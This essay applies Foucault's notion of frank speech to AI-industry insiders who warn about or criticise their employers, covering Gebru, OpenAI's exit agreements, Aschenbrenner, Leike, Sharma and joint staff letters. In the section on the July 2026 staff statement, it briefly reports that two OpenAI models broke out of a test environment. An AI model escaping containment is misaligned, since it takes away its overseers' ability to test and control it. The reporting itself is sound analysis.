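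Google's account may explain part of what happened in both cases. Gebru did raise the possibility of leaving, and any large employer would take the copying of files out of its systems seriously. But Gebru had proposed discussing a departure date, and Google chose to end her employment at once, with the dispute over the paper unresolved. Even if Google's stated reasons were sincere, the danger was real, because criticism had brought both women into conflict with people who could dismiss them. Mitchell also knew more about the risk than Gebru had, because she had just seen Gebru lose her job.

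The paper came out in March 2021. Mitchell signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym that people at Google almost certainly recognized. She later joined the AI company Hugging Face, and Gebru founded her own research institute within a year, so neither woman's career ended. But both lost their jobs at one of the few companies building the systems they studied.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

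OpenAI's exit agreement became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported on the company's exit documents in Vox. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Piper wrote that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed was a violation.

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter requiring anyone with vested equity to sign a general release within 60 days to keep it. The release contained the ban on criticism, and in return for signing, employees got only the shares they had already earned. In at least two cases OpenAI allowed seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for another two weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity.

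One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened, in new papers, to exclude people who did not sign from future tender offers, which would leave them with shares they could not sell. The incorporation documents for the company that held the equity gave OpenAI wide discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero.

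Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He concluded from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed the paperwork. After thinking hard about it with his wife, he refused, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

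TIME puts the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo discussed the sacrifice on the online forum LessWrong after a user suggested that donors should compensate him. He found the shares hard to value but thought they had made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. On TIME's figure, giving them up would have left the family with roughly $350,000 at most. He also said that they were doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

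Kokotajlo was still not completely free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He was paying mainly for the option to criticise the company later, and when he wrote on the forum he was not yet sure what he would say.

On 18 May, a day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it dated from 2019 and that staff had noticed the problem about a month before. Piper then published documents signed by executives. Gizmodo lists Altman and Kwon among those who reportedly signed provisions allowing the company to take equity back. Altman may have signed without reading every clause,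 but his signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision.

OpenAI backed down within a week. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, but not those it had promised not to criticise in return. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo kept his vested units despite refusing to sign.

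The reversal left former employees only partly protected. thezvi notes that OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce the old clauses, which is weaker than cancelling them. A spokesperson also said that former employees had always been able to sell shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. That assurance covers a researcher who joins a competitor, but it is unclear whether a public critic could sell on the same terms.

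Some people spoke out more openly afterwards. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief supporting part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One of the twelve stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Such a statement might have cost its author a great deal of money under those agreements.

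### The same sentence from three employees

Suppose three people at one AI company each post, under their own names, "My company releases models before it has tested them properly." Each has received $1.5 million in shares, OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

Asha still works at the company, and none of her $1.5 million in shares has vested. If the company dismisses her for the post, she loses all the shares and her salary. If she thinks there is a one in three chance of that, her expected loss in shares is $500,000. If she resigned first, she would forfeit the shares by leaving, and the post would cost her no further equity. Jacob Coxon was in that position when he left Anthropic.

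Ben has already left the company. His shares, worth $1.5 million, have vested, but his contract lets the company cancel them if he criticises it, as OpenAI's exit agreement did. If he also puts the chance of punishment at one in three, posting the sentence has an expected cost of $500,000. If he hasn't been able to sell the shares by next year, the company will still be able to cancel them.

Carla has left the company and sold her shares, so it can no longer cancel them. If she signed a non-disparagement clause before selling, the company can still sue her, and the damages might exceed the $1.5 million she received. If she signed nothing, she may lose some friends and a reference by saying the sentence.

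Ben's case comes closest to the danger Foucault had in mind, because the person he criticises would inflict the loss in response to what he says. Asha's loss is of the same kind if she speaks while employed. If she resigns first, most of her loss comes from leaving, and a colleague who quietly left for another career would bear it too.

What an employee stands to lose depends a good deal on vesting terms, which companies change. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its six-month wait before new employees' shares begin to vest (Fortune, 2025). A new recruit there would now have less to lose by leaving early than one at a company that still has a waiting period.

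Andrew Ho's situation falls between Ben's and Carla's. Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and posted advice to his former colleagues the next morning. He thought the leading AI companies were overvalued and recommended selling shares at the next opportunity. He told Roytburg (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026) that he had about $700,000 in vested OpenAI shares, a huge part of his net worth, and could not legally sell them until some time after the company's stock market listing.

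Ho was arguing against his own financial interest, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But he was not in much danger from his listener. If the shares fell by half, as he thought possible, he would lose $350,000, but he would probably have lost it even if he had posted nothing. His new business was more vulnerable, because he was starting a company to sell training data to the AI companies whose valuations he had just criticised, and any of them could buy elsewhere.

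### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He gave his account that June in a long podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi summarises.

Aschenbrenner said that he wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI did not adequately protect its models and research secrets from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Later, company representatives questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. He had also declined to sign the letter in which most employees demanded that the board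 resign after it dismissed Altman in November 2023.

The main reason OpenAI gave for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Months earlier, he had sent a brainstorming document on safety to some outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the confidential parts and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming during the investigation, but he said he had forgotten whom he sent the document to. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned.

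An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security.

The two accounts contradict each other on the most important point, and no public document settles it. A company may dismiss someone for sharing documents outside, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to be strict about leaks. But the line it reportedly objected to sounds like a weak ground for dismissal, since thezvi notes that the superalignment team had publicly worked towards a similar date. Although Aschenbrenner has a grievance, his version seems more plausible.

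Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked shares he already owned, Aschenbrenner gave up shares he did not yet own. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first shares, worth nearly $1 million, would have vested, and offered them to him if he signed the exit documents. He refused. thezvi considers this offer more legitimate than the terms Kokotajlo faced, because the company was at least giving Aschenbrenner something in return for his silence, but suspects that it timed the dismissal to gain this leverage.

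If Aschenbrenner is right about why OpenAI fired him, his most dangerous act was sending a document to the board, which was supposed to oversee the company. The interview he gave later reached a much larger audience, but by then OpenAI could no longer fire him.

### How often whistleblowers suffer reprisals

Famous cases are a poor guide to the odds of being punished for speaking up, because warnings that managers accept rarely make the news. Surveys in other workplaces give a better idea, though their results depend heavily on who was asked.

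About 42,000 federal civil servants answered a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects them from improper treatment. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source, about one in three said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The board had found a similar share in 1992. The Ethics Resource Center's 2011 national survey found that 22 per cent of private-company employees who reported misconduct felt that someone had retaliated against them.

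The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found much worse outcomes in 1999. They compared whistleblowers from many occupations across the United States with employees who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Of the whistleblowers, 69 per cent lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64 per cent said employers in their field had blacklisted them.

The large surveys included employees who mentioned a small problem to a supervisor, while Rothschild and Miethe studied people whose disclosures had made them whistleblowers in a fuller sense. People who have suffered for speaking are also easier to find and more willing to take part, which probably raises the 69 per cent figure. All these studies rely on what employees reported, and an employee may mistake an ordinary bad review for revenge, or not realise that they were denied a promotion because they complained.

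A researcher who raises a routine concern with a manager at an AI company probably faces odds closer to the lower figures. One who accuses the company by name in a newspaper is more like the people Rothschild and Miethe studied. In 2005 the psychologists Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples of 18,781 people in total and concluded that the situation predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. So how the company treated its last critic is a better guide to the danger than the researcher's own good record or tactful manner.

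### The rich, the mistaken and the famous

Many readers find it hard to see AI researchers as being in danger. If a company gives its average employee $1.5 million in shares in a year, a critic who loses a job there is much better off financially than a nurse who reports her hospital and then cannot pay the rent. Other employers also compete to hire experienced AI researchers.

However, high pay can make people less free to speak when much of it is in shares they cannot yet sell. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 if Altman did not return, and that his return meant their equity could be worth millions. Some no doubt admired him. But an employee whose family's future depends on the share price has a strong reason to stay quiet about anything that might lower it, and that reason gets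 stronger as the price rises.

The objection is stronger against people who have already sold their equity. A researcher with $10 million in the bank and no contract forbidding criticism risks about as much as the man in Foucault's example who criticizes a friend's bad behavior. Speaking can still be parrhesia, since a friendship may matter more to the researcher than the money, but it is a mild form. Well-paid AI researchers usually face real danger when they speak, but it seldom ruins them. Kokotajlo is the clearest exception among these cases because he risked most of what his family owned, though even he expected to manage without it.

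Donors could reduce the danger further. If they followed simeon_c's suggestion and promised in advance to repay people who refuse such agreements, Ben could publish his sentence without losing much money, and the company could no longer use the money to keep him quiet. Another forum user thought funding a lawsuit might be more effective, because a ruling against such clauses would protect everyone and would not leave the company with the money.

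A speaker may also overestimate the danger. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and perhaps it never would have, in which case Kokotajlo's $2 million was in less danger than he thought. But the company had warned him in writing that it could take the shares, and like Dion at the court of Dionysius, he could not know whether it would.

An imagined threat does not meet Foucault's condition. A researcher who expects to be killed for mildly criticizing a chatbot may need great courage to publish, but no powerful listener has put him at risk. The useful test is whether a sensible person who knew what the speaker knew would have seen a serious chance of harm. Companies have some interest in keeping that chance unclear. OpenAI's threat seems to have kept people quiet for years without the company ever having to carry it out.

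Fame is harder to deal with, because a speaker can lose one thing and gain another by the same act. Aschenbrenner lost a job and nearly $1 million in shares. Two months later he published a 165-page essay on the future of AI that made him widely known, and he later started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Kokotajlo got a profile in TIME and now leads the AI Futures Project. On the forum where he described his sacrifice, one user argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety. Refusing to sign helps a person's career among people who share that view.

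Ross quotes Foucault's remark, from his 1976 lectures, that power "institutionalises, professionalises and rewards" the pursuit of truth. The remark fits some AI critics uncomfortably well. A critic with a book contract, a foundation salary and invitations to testify before legislators has left one institution and found support in others.

These rewards do not cancel the danger in Foucault's sense, because they come from a different audience. OpenAI could still have taken Kokotajlo's shares, however much his supporters admired him for giving them up. The rewards matter only to the extent that the speaker could foresee them. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, no former OpenAI employee had become well known for doing so, and he wrote at the time that he was a bit scared of media attention. Someone who resigns from an AI company today has seen several critics become famous and can reasonably expect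 at least a few interviews.

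## Criticism and duty: why insiders speak, and to whom

Foucault's two remaining conditions are that a parrhesiast criticises someone more powerful, and does so from a sense of duty while free to stay silent. Suppose a court orders an engineer at an AI company to produce test results that embarrass her employer. She tells the truth and may suffer for it, but she is not a parrhesiast, because she had no choice. If she had taken the same results to her chief executive unasked, because she thought he ought to face them, she would have met both conditions.

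Outsiders rarely hear of warnings like that. The best-known warnings of recent years went to everybody at once, in posts on X or open letters, so it is hard to say who the listener was.

### Employer, government or readers

In *Discourse and Truth*, Foucault describes frank speech at a royal court as a game with three parties. The adviser criticises the king on behalf of the people, who are not present. A researcher who posts criticism on X changes this arrangement, because the people hear it at the same time as whoever is in the king's position.

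If the employer is the listener, the post is criticism from below as long as the company can still hurt the author. Scholars who treat whistleblowing as a modern form of parrhesia usually have this relationship in mind. *The ethico-politics of whistleblowing*, for example, describes a speaker who addresses power "from below" and risks exclusion and stigma.

A government is more powerful than both the researcher and the company, but a researcher who posts a request for it to restrain AI companies is not criticising it. He is more like a subject who petitions the king about a violent neighbour. He becomes a parrhesiast towards the government only if he tells it that it is at fault, for example for letting companies test dangerous models unsupervised.

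The readers of a post can insult its author but, unlike the Athenian assembly, cannot exile anyone. If they already dislike the AI industry, a researcher who calls AI companies reckless does not contradict them either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and adds that such opposition barely registered in May 2024. Many respondents worried about electricity prices, so the survey is only a rough guide to how they feel about AI. Still, someone who denounces AI companies in 2026 tells many readers what they want to hear, which is how Isocrates described the speakers Athens tolerated.

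The same online thread can therefore be parrhesia towards an employer, a petition to a government and a popular speech to its readers. It seems most sensible to define the listener as the person or institution that the speaker both criticises and has reason to fear. For AI researchers, that is nearly always the employer, even when the thread is not addressed to it.

### Those who left

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how members respond when a firm, a party or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first. Voice works better when those in charge believe the complainer might leave. But the members who care most about quality often leave early, so the organisation loses its best critics.

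Parrhesia is a kind of voice, so a resignation counts as parrhesia only if the person says something with it. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported on two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team who left in the same week of May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build human-level AI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Whatever Sutskever had said in private, he left without criticizing the company in public. Leike had raised his disagreements inside the company, and when he gave up on that and left, he made them public.

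Leike also disclosed that his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power that AI research needs, although OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the team, as Lawfare recalls. This does not prove that the company broke its pledge, but outsiders could not easily have known about the shortage, so his thread contains more whistleblowing than Coxon's. OpenAI dissolved the team as he left and moved its work into other research groups.

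Most of Leike's thread criticised OpenAI's leaders. He posted it on the day the press revealed the exit agreements that let the company threaten a departing critic's shares. At the end he told the staff to act with the gravity their work called for, and said he was counting on them to change the culture. Foucault would not count this part as parrhesia, since the staff had no power over Leike. But it made sense to address them, because six months earlier they had helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to quit, so they knew they could overrule a board.

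Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to classify. He had led the company's safeguards research team for a year, according to Elliott's *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*. In his resignation letter, which he reproduces in full in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he thanks his colleagues warmly and says that the world is in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI is only one. He comes closest to an accusation when he writes about how hard it is to let values govern actions. He says he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

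The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) reads the letter as a moral resignation that laments rather than accuses. That seems right, since the letter spreads its criticism over Sharma himself, his employer and the whole of society, which gives no one in particular much reason to be angry. But a footnote suggests that he had been more direct in private. He says there that he wrote about these pressures in greater detail in two internal documents, one of them on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability, and that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. If the documents told Anthropic's leaders what they were doing wrong, Sharma practised parrhesia in them rather than in the letter, which was a farewell.

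Gizmodo asked whether Sharma would now blow the whistle, and answered by quoting his hope to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". He then announced a period of silence. Mocking him for this is a little unfair, because he says he meant his letter only as an honest goodbye and did not expect it to spread.

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, came closer to Foucault's model, with much less publicity, because he criticised his employer directly while it could still dismiss him. Futurism reports that before quitting, he shared an internal message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm. Outsiders learn of internal criticism like this only if someone repeats it.

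Hirschman noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among the people the public school educates. Leaving an AI company is incomplete in the same way, because a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has no reason to feel safer after resigning. That gives people like Leike and Coxon a reason to keep speaking after they leave.

### Those who stayed

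Three Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon's thread and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

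Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are, and that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

In Hirschman's terms, this is voice combined with loyalty. Talking about extinction was probably not very risky, since Elliott notes that Anthropic's own bosses have repeatedly warned of it. Saying that the company had no plan was bolder, because a stock market listing was possibly weeks away. Hubinger's post was also partly self-criticism, because he leads some of the people who would have to produce the plan.

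Criticism is also part of Hubinger's job. In *evhub's Shortform*, he asked users of the forum LessWrong what Anthropic should do differently, explaining that one of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's core responsibilities is to identify where the company might be making a mistake about safety. Ceva and Bocchiola think whistleblowing should work in a similar way. As Jing (2024) describes their view in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, an organisation needs its members to report faults so that it can correct itself, so a whistleblower is simply doing a job. Jing objects that this works only where the organisation is already fairly open.

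Hubinger can be a parrhesiast even though he is paid to find mistakes, since royal advisers also had a duty to be frank. The greater problem is that a company's managers may get used to an in-house critic and stop listening. Hirschman described this happening to American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues gave them the role of official dissenter, heard them out and discounted their views in advance. Because nobody expected these officials to resign, they also lost their strongest means of pressure, the threat to do so. Hubinger replied to Coxon in public, so he at least reached people who were not yet used to discounting him.

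### More than 1,300 signatures

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of the research themselves. An early version carried 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August the software developer Willison (2026) was quoting 1,324.

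The statement is better described as a petition than as parrhesia. Its signatories have less power than the government they address, but they hardly criticise it or their employers. The statement says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it does not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An employee who signs the same text as the chief executive has little reason to fear the chief executive's anger.

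Another staff letter of 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", comes much closer. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees at the two companies urged their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The signatories addressed their own superiors and asked for something that could cost their employers a great deal. Both companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, so the request may have been unwelcome.

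Signing a joint letter is probably not parrhesia. Foucault's formula, "I am the one who thinks this", is in the first person singular. The drafters of a joint letter look for words that every signatory can accept, so the result may be nobody's exact opinion. Each signatory also risks less as the list grows, since a company cannot easily fire hundreds of its researchers. The first person to sign risks more than later signatories because they do not know whether anyone will follow.

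Some of the July signatories also wrote personal comments on the early version, 76 in all. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. His comment goes well beyond the joint statement and has the frankness it lacks, though he blames everyone in the race and does not single out OpenAI.

A joint letter can show that many people share a view, which a lone speaker cannot do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed a joint statement because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. "We Will Not Be Divided" similarly argued that the government could play the companies off against each other only while none of them knew where the others stood. Having many signatories makes these letters less like parrhesia, but it also makes them useful.

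Like anonymous tips, anonymous signatures, such as some on the 2024 Right to Warn letter, fall short of parrhesia because the people behind them do not openly stand by their words.

Large letters can also make people less free to stay silent, because colleagues may notice a missing name. This was probably not a serious problem in July, since the 1,324 signers were a small part of the workforce at companies that include Google and Meta. It was more serious at OpenAI in November 2023, when Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter against the board.

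### Ellsberg's decision and Kenny's attachments

Foucault says the parrhesiast feels a duty to speak, but he says little about how an employee comes to feel it. Two groups of organisation scholars who drew on his work explain this differently.

Weiskopf and Willmott (2013), in *Ethics as Critical Practice*, examine Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. They understand ethics as the practice of questioning the moral rules one works under, and so redefining one's relations to oneself and to others. They combine Foucault on truth-telling with the philosopher Jacques Derrida on responsible decisions. Derrida thought that someone who merely applies a rule has calculated an answer rather than made a decision. The rules Ellsberg worked under required secrecy and loyalty, so he had to decide without relying on them.

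Ellsberg's life fits this account well. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* follows his memoir from the early 1960s, when he was a "dedicated cold warrior", to the early 1970s, when he was a hero of the antiwar movement. On a flight home from Vietnam, he told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the war was going badly. McNamara agreed, then got off the plane and lied to the press. History News Network retells a dramatic version in which Ellsberg goes more or less straight from the flight to the photocopier. It calls this version "almost true", but the flight was in 1966 and he began copying in 1969. Ellsberg describes in *Speer* how he gave himself up by appointment at the US Attorney's office in Boston after the newspapers published the documents in 1971.

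The only evidence for this account is a single famous case, offered as an illustration. Much of what we know about Ellsberg's reasons comes from his own memoir, published three decades after the leak. People who change slowly may later remember the change as a decision.

In *Whistleblower Subjectivities*, Kenny, Fotaki and Vandekerckhove (2020) argue that whistleblowers remain passionately attached to the norms of their organisation and profession, even after severe reprisals. Drawing on their own recent data and the work of the philosopher Judith Butler, they reject the picture of the whistleblower as a fearless truth-teller who is independent of the organisation. They argue that this attachment explains whistleblowers better than conscious risk-taking or self-reinvention does. On this view, an auditor reports a fraud because that is what auditors do, and may be astonished when the firm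 punishes her. Kenny and her colleagues add that calling whistleblowers extraordinary heroes makes it easy to forget that they need practical help.

This evidence covers more than one celebrated leak, but a study of whistleblowers cannot show how many equally attached colleagues kept quiet. MacCarthy is careful not to offer a causal explanation in a thesis on whistleblowing episodes, which aims to understand how self, role and system interact. Attachment to an employer can also silence people. According to Common Dreams, Ellsberg later studied how organisations teach members to put loyalty to the boss or the "team" above their obligations to others.

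The two accounts are closer than they look. FETL's (2020) research review covers Kenny's work alongside studies that describe whistleblowers as acting on principle, and a person can be attached to a principle. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch (2016) take a middle position, in which a speaker's surroundings shape truth-telling but do not determine it.

Leike fits Kenny's account better. He complained that OpenAI was neglecting what his field required and urged his colleagues to take those requirements seriously. He now works at Anthropic, whereas Coxon, who is closer to Ellsberg, left the industry. Sharma partly resembles both, since he wrote affectionately about Anthropic but wanted to set aside the structures that had held him and see what emerged.

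Sharma also wrote that it had become clear what he "must do". Someone who feels this way may not feel free to stay silent, but that does not violate Foucault's condition, which rules out compulsion by judges or torturers but not by conscience. Jing is more suspicious of conscience and uses Foucault's earlier work to argue that power forms it. A man who denounced a neighbour to the church for witchcraft may also have been following his conscience. The example gives good reason not to treat a sense of duty as evidence that the speaker is right, but it hardly shows that Leike or Sharma had no choice.

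### Warning of catastrophe while building AI

People who say that AI could kill everyone and then go back to work on it seem to contradict themselves, and Laches would have disliked their speeches for that reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter, and on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reports.

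Stanciuc calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies in such a dilemma would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Someone in this position can sincerely want the race to end and still take part in it. Asking a government for a way to slow everyone down at once, as Pachocki did, is consistent with that.

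An employee can also argue that staying reduces the danger. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if her relatively careful company stays at the front and 12 per cent if it drops out. She can be terrified of the 10 per cent and still be right to stay. But if her company's presence makes its rivals hurry, the figures may be reversed, and she makes things worse by staying. Nobody can measure either figure, and an employee with valuable shares has a strong motive to believe that her company's presence lowers the risk. Staff at every company can also tell themselves that theirs is the most responsible, and most of them must be wrong.

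A safety researcher whose replacement would be less careful can make this argument more convincingly than a pretraining researcher, who has to rely on the whole chain of reasoning about which company develops advanced AI first.

Whether an employee should stay or leave also depends on the kind of duty they have. Jing distinguishes theories that require people to speak when they can prevent harm from those that require them to avoid complicity in wrongdoing, whatever the consequences. A duty to prevent harm may be a reason to stay, if an insider can do more good than an outside critic. But if building the technology at this speed is itself wrong, a duty to avoid complicity is a reason to leave even when leaving changes nothing. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, so they may disagree about which duty applies, or about the 10 and the 12 per cent.

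Employees who stay could answer the charge more convincingly by saying in advance what would make them leave. Otherwise they can keep claiming that things would be worse without them, no matter how dangerous the work becomes.

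## The listener: how those in power receive a warning

A speaker can meet all of Foucault's conditions and still achieve nothing, because the outcome depends largely on the listener. In his lectures in Paris and at Berkeley, Foucault discussed several scenes from Greek drama and history in which a frank speaker and a more powerful listener agree on terms before the speaker says anything dangerous. This agreement is called the parrhesiastic pact.

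### Three Greek pacts

In Euripides' *Bacchae*, a herdsman comes down from the mountains to tell Pentheus, the king of Thebes, what the city's women are doing there in honour of the god Dionysus. He first asks whether he may speak freely or should hold back, because he fears the king's temper. Pentheus says that the herdsman has nothing to fear, and that he will instead punish the man who led the women astray. Foucault reads this as an exchange between a king who lacks the truth and a herdsman who lacks power. The herdsman gives a full report, and in return the king agrees not to punish him for it. The promise lowers the herdsman's risk but does not remove it, because the king could break his word.

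The herdsman describes women tearing cattle apart with their bare hands and advises Pentheus to welcome the god into the city. Pentheus keeps his word and does the herdsman no harm, but he rejects the advice and calls out the army. Later in the play the women, led by the king's own mother, tear him apart. The pact covers only what happens to the speaker, so a listener can honour it fully and still disregard the warning.

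The promise in Euripides' *Electra* is also unreliable, though less obviously. Queen Clytemnestra has killed her husband, Agamemnon, and their daughter Electra lives in poverty. Clytemnestra defends the killing and invites Electra to answer freely. Electra makes her mother confirm that there will be no punishment, then says the killing was unjust. The queen keeps her promise, but Electra and her brother Orestes kill her soon afterwards. Foucault pointed out that the pact had become a trap for the person who granted it.

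Managers who invite frank criticism take a risk like Clytemnestra's, though a much milder one, because a candid internal memo may later appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This helps explain why AI companies like confidentiality agreements, which also stopped Mrinank Sharma from publishing what he had written to his colleagues at Anthropic.

According to the historian Thucydides, Pericles advised the Athenians in 432 BCE to refuse Sparta's demands, which meant war. Besides his own safety, he wanted those who agreed with him to stand by the decision if things went badly, or else to claim no credit if things went well. Two years later, after Spartan troops had ravaged the countryside and plague had broken out in the city, the Athenians blamed Pericles for persuading them. He replied that he was the same man and that they had changed. They fined him, but soon afterwards elected him general again.

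A listener breaks the pact by punishing the speaker or, on Pericles' terms, by disowning a decision they made together. Because the listener offered protection in exchange for the truth, the speaker breaks the pact by lying or holding something back. If neither of them could break it, the speaker would be in no danger and Foucault would no longer call the speech parrhesia, though few employees would object to the added safety.

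### Reprisal, silence and procedure

Firing a critic does not answer the criticism, and it may make the critic more believable because it shows that speaking was dangerous. But a reprisal gives people something else to argue about. Much of the public argument over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 was about whether she had resigned or been fired, and a reader could follow it closely without learning what was in her paper on language models.

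If the company says nothing, outsiders have to judge the claim by what they know of the speaker. According to paddo, earlier researchers who resigned over safety were met with silence, and Coxon's thread spread so much further because people inside the companies confirmed it. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, and Anthropic gave CBS a standard statement about its safeguards. But Coxon's former colleagues backed him under their own names, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". These replies must have helped, but Coxon also had the support of a national newspaper, a huge stock market listing was approaching, and people had just seen a summer of AI break-ins. It is therefore hard to say how much of his audience he owed to the replies.

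A company or public body can also refer the warning to an official procedure. *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace* (Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch, 2016) examines how this affects frank speech, using the case of Guido Strack, a section leader at the European Union's publications office from 1995 to 2002. Strack spoke out about malpractice in 2001 and officially reported alleged financial misconduct in 2002.

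The study follows this one case, looking at the ways of telling the truth that were available in Strack's organisation and the effects of each. It does not ask what sort of person becomes a whistleblower. The organisation's norms contradicted one another, and its staff had found "working solutions" that kept the contradictions manageable. An office might, for example, have strict rules for approving payments but deadlines that nobody can meet by following them, so people get used to approving first and checking later. Someone who says openly that this is wrong threatens an arrangement that everyone else depends on. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch call such a moment a "critical opening", because it could change both the speaker and the organisation.

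They argue that the organisation turned Strack's frank speech into truth-telling regulated by set procedures. This has advantages, since investigators can demand documents that the speaker cannot get, and the accused can reply. But the speaker loses control of the claim, and the investigators consider only the part of it that their rules cover. A procedure designed to find misconduct would barely address Coxon's complaint, because racing to build AI is legal.

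Official procedures also tend to raise questions about the speaker, such as whether he used the right channel or bears a grudge. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch note that public debate casts whistleblowers as either heroes or traitors, and both labels focus attention on the person. Strack's later dealings with his employer had little to do with his original report. According to a 2013 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, he was on sick leave from March 2004 and retired on health grounds in April 2005. He won the case, which was about how much unused holiday he could carry over, but the ruling did not establish whether there had been financial misconduct. The dates do not show that making the report caused his illness, and a single case cannot show how often official reports end like this.

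### Amodei's agreement with Coxon

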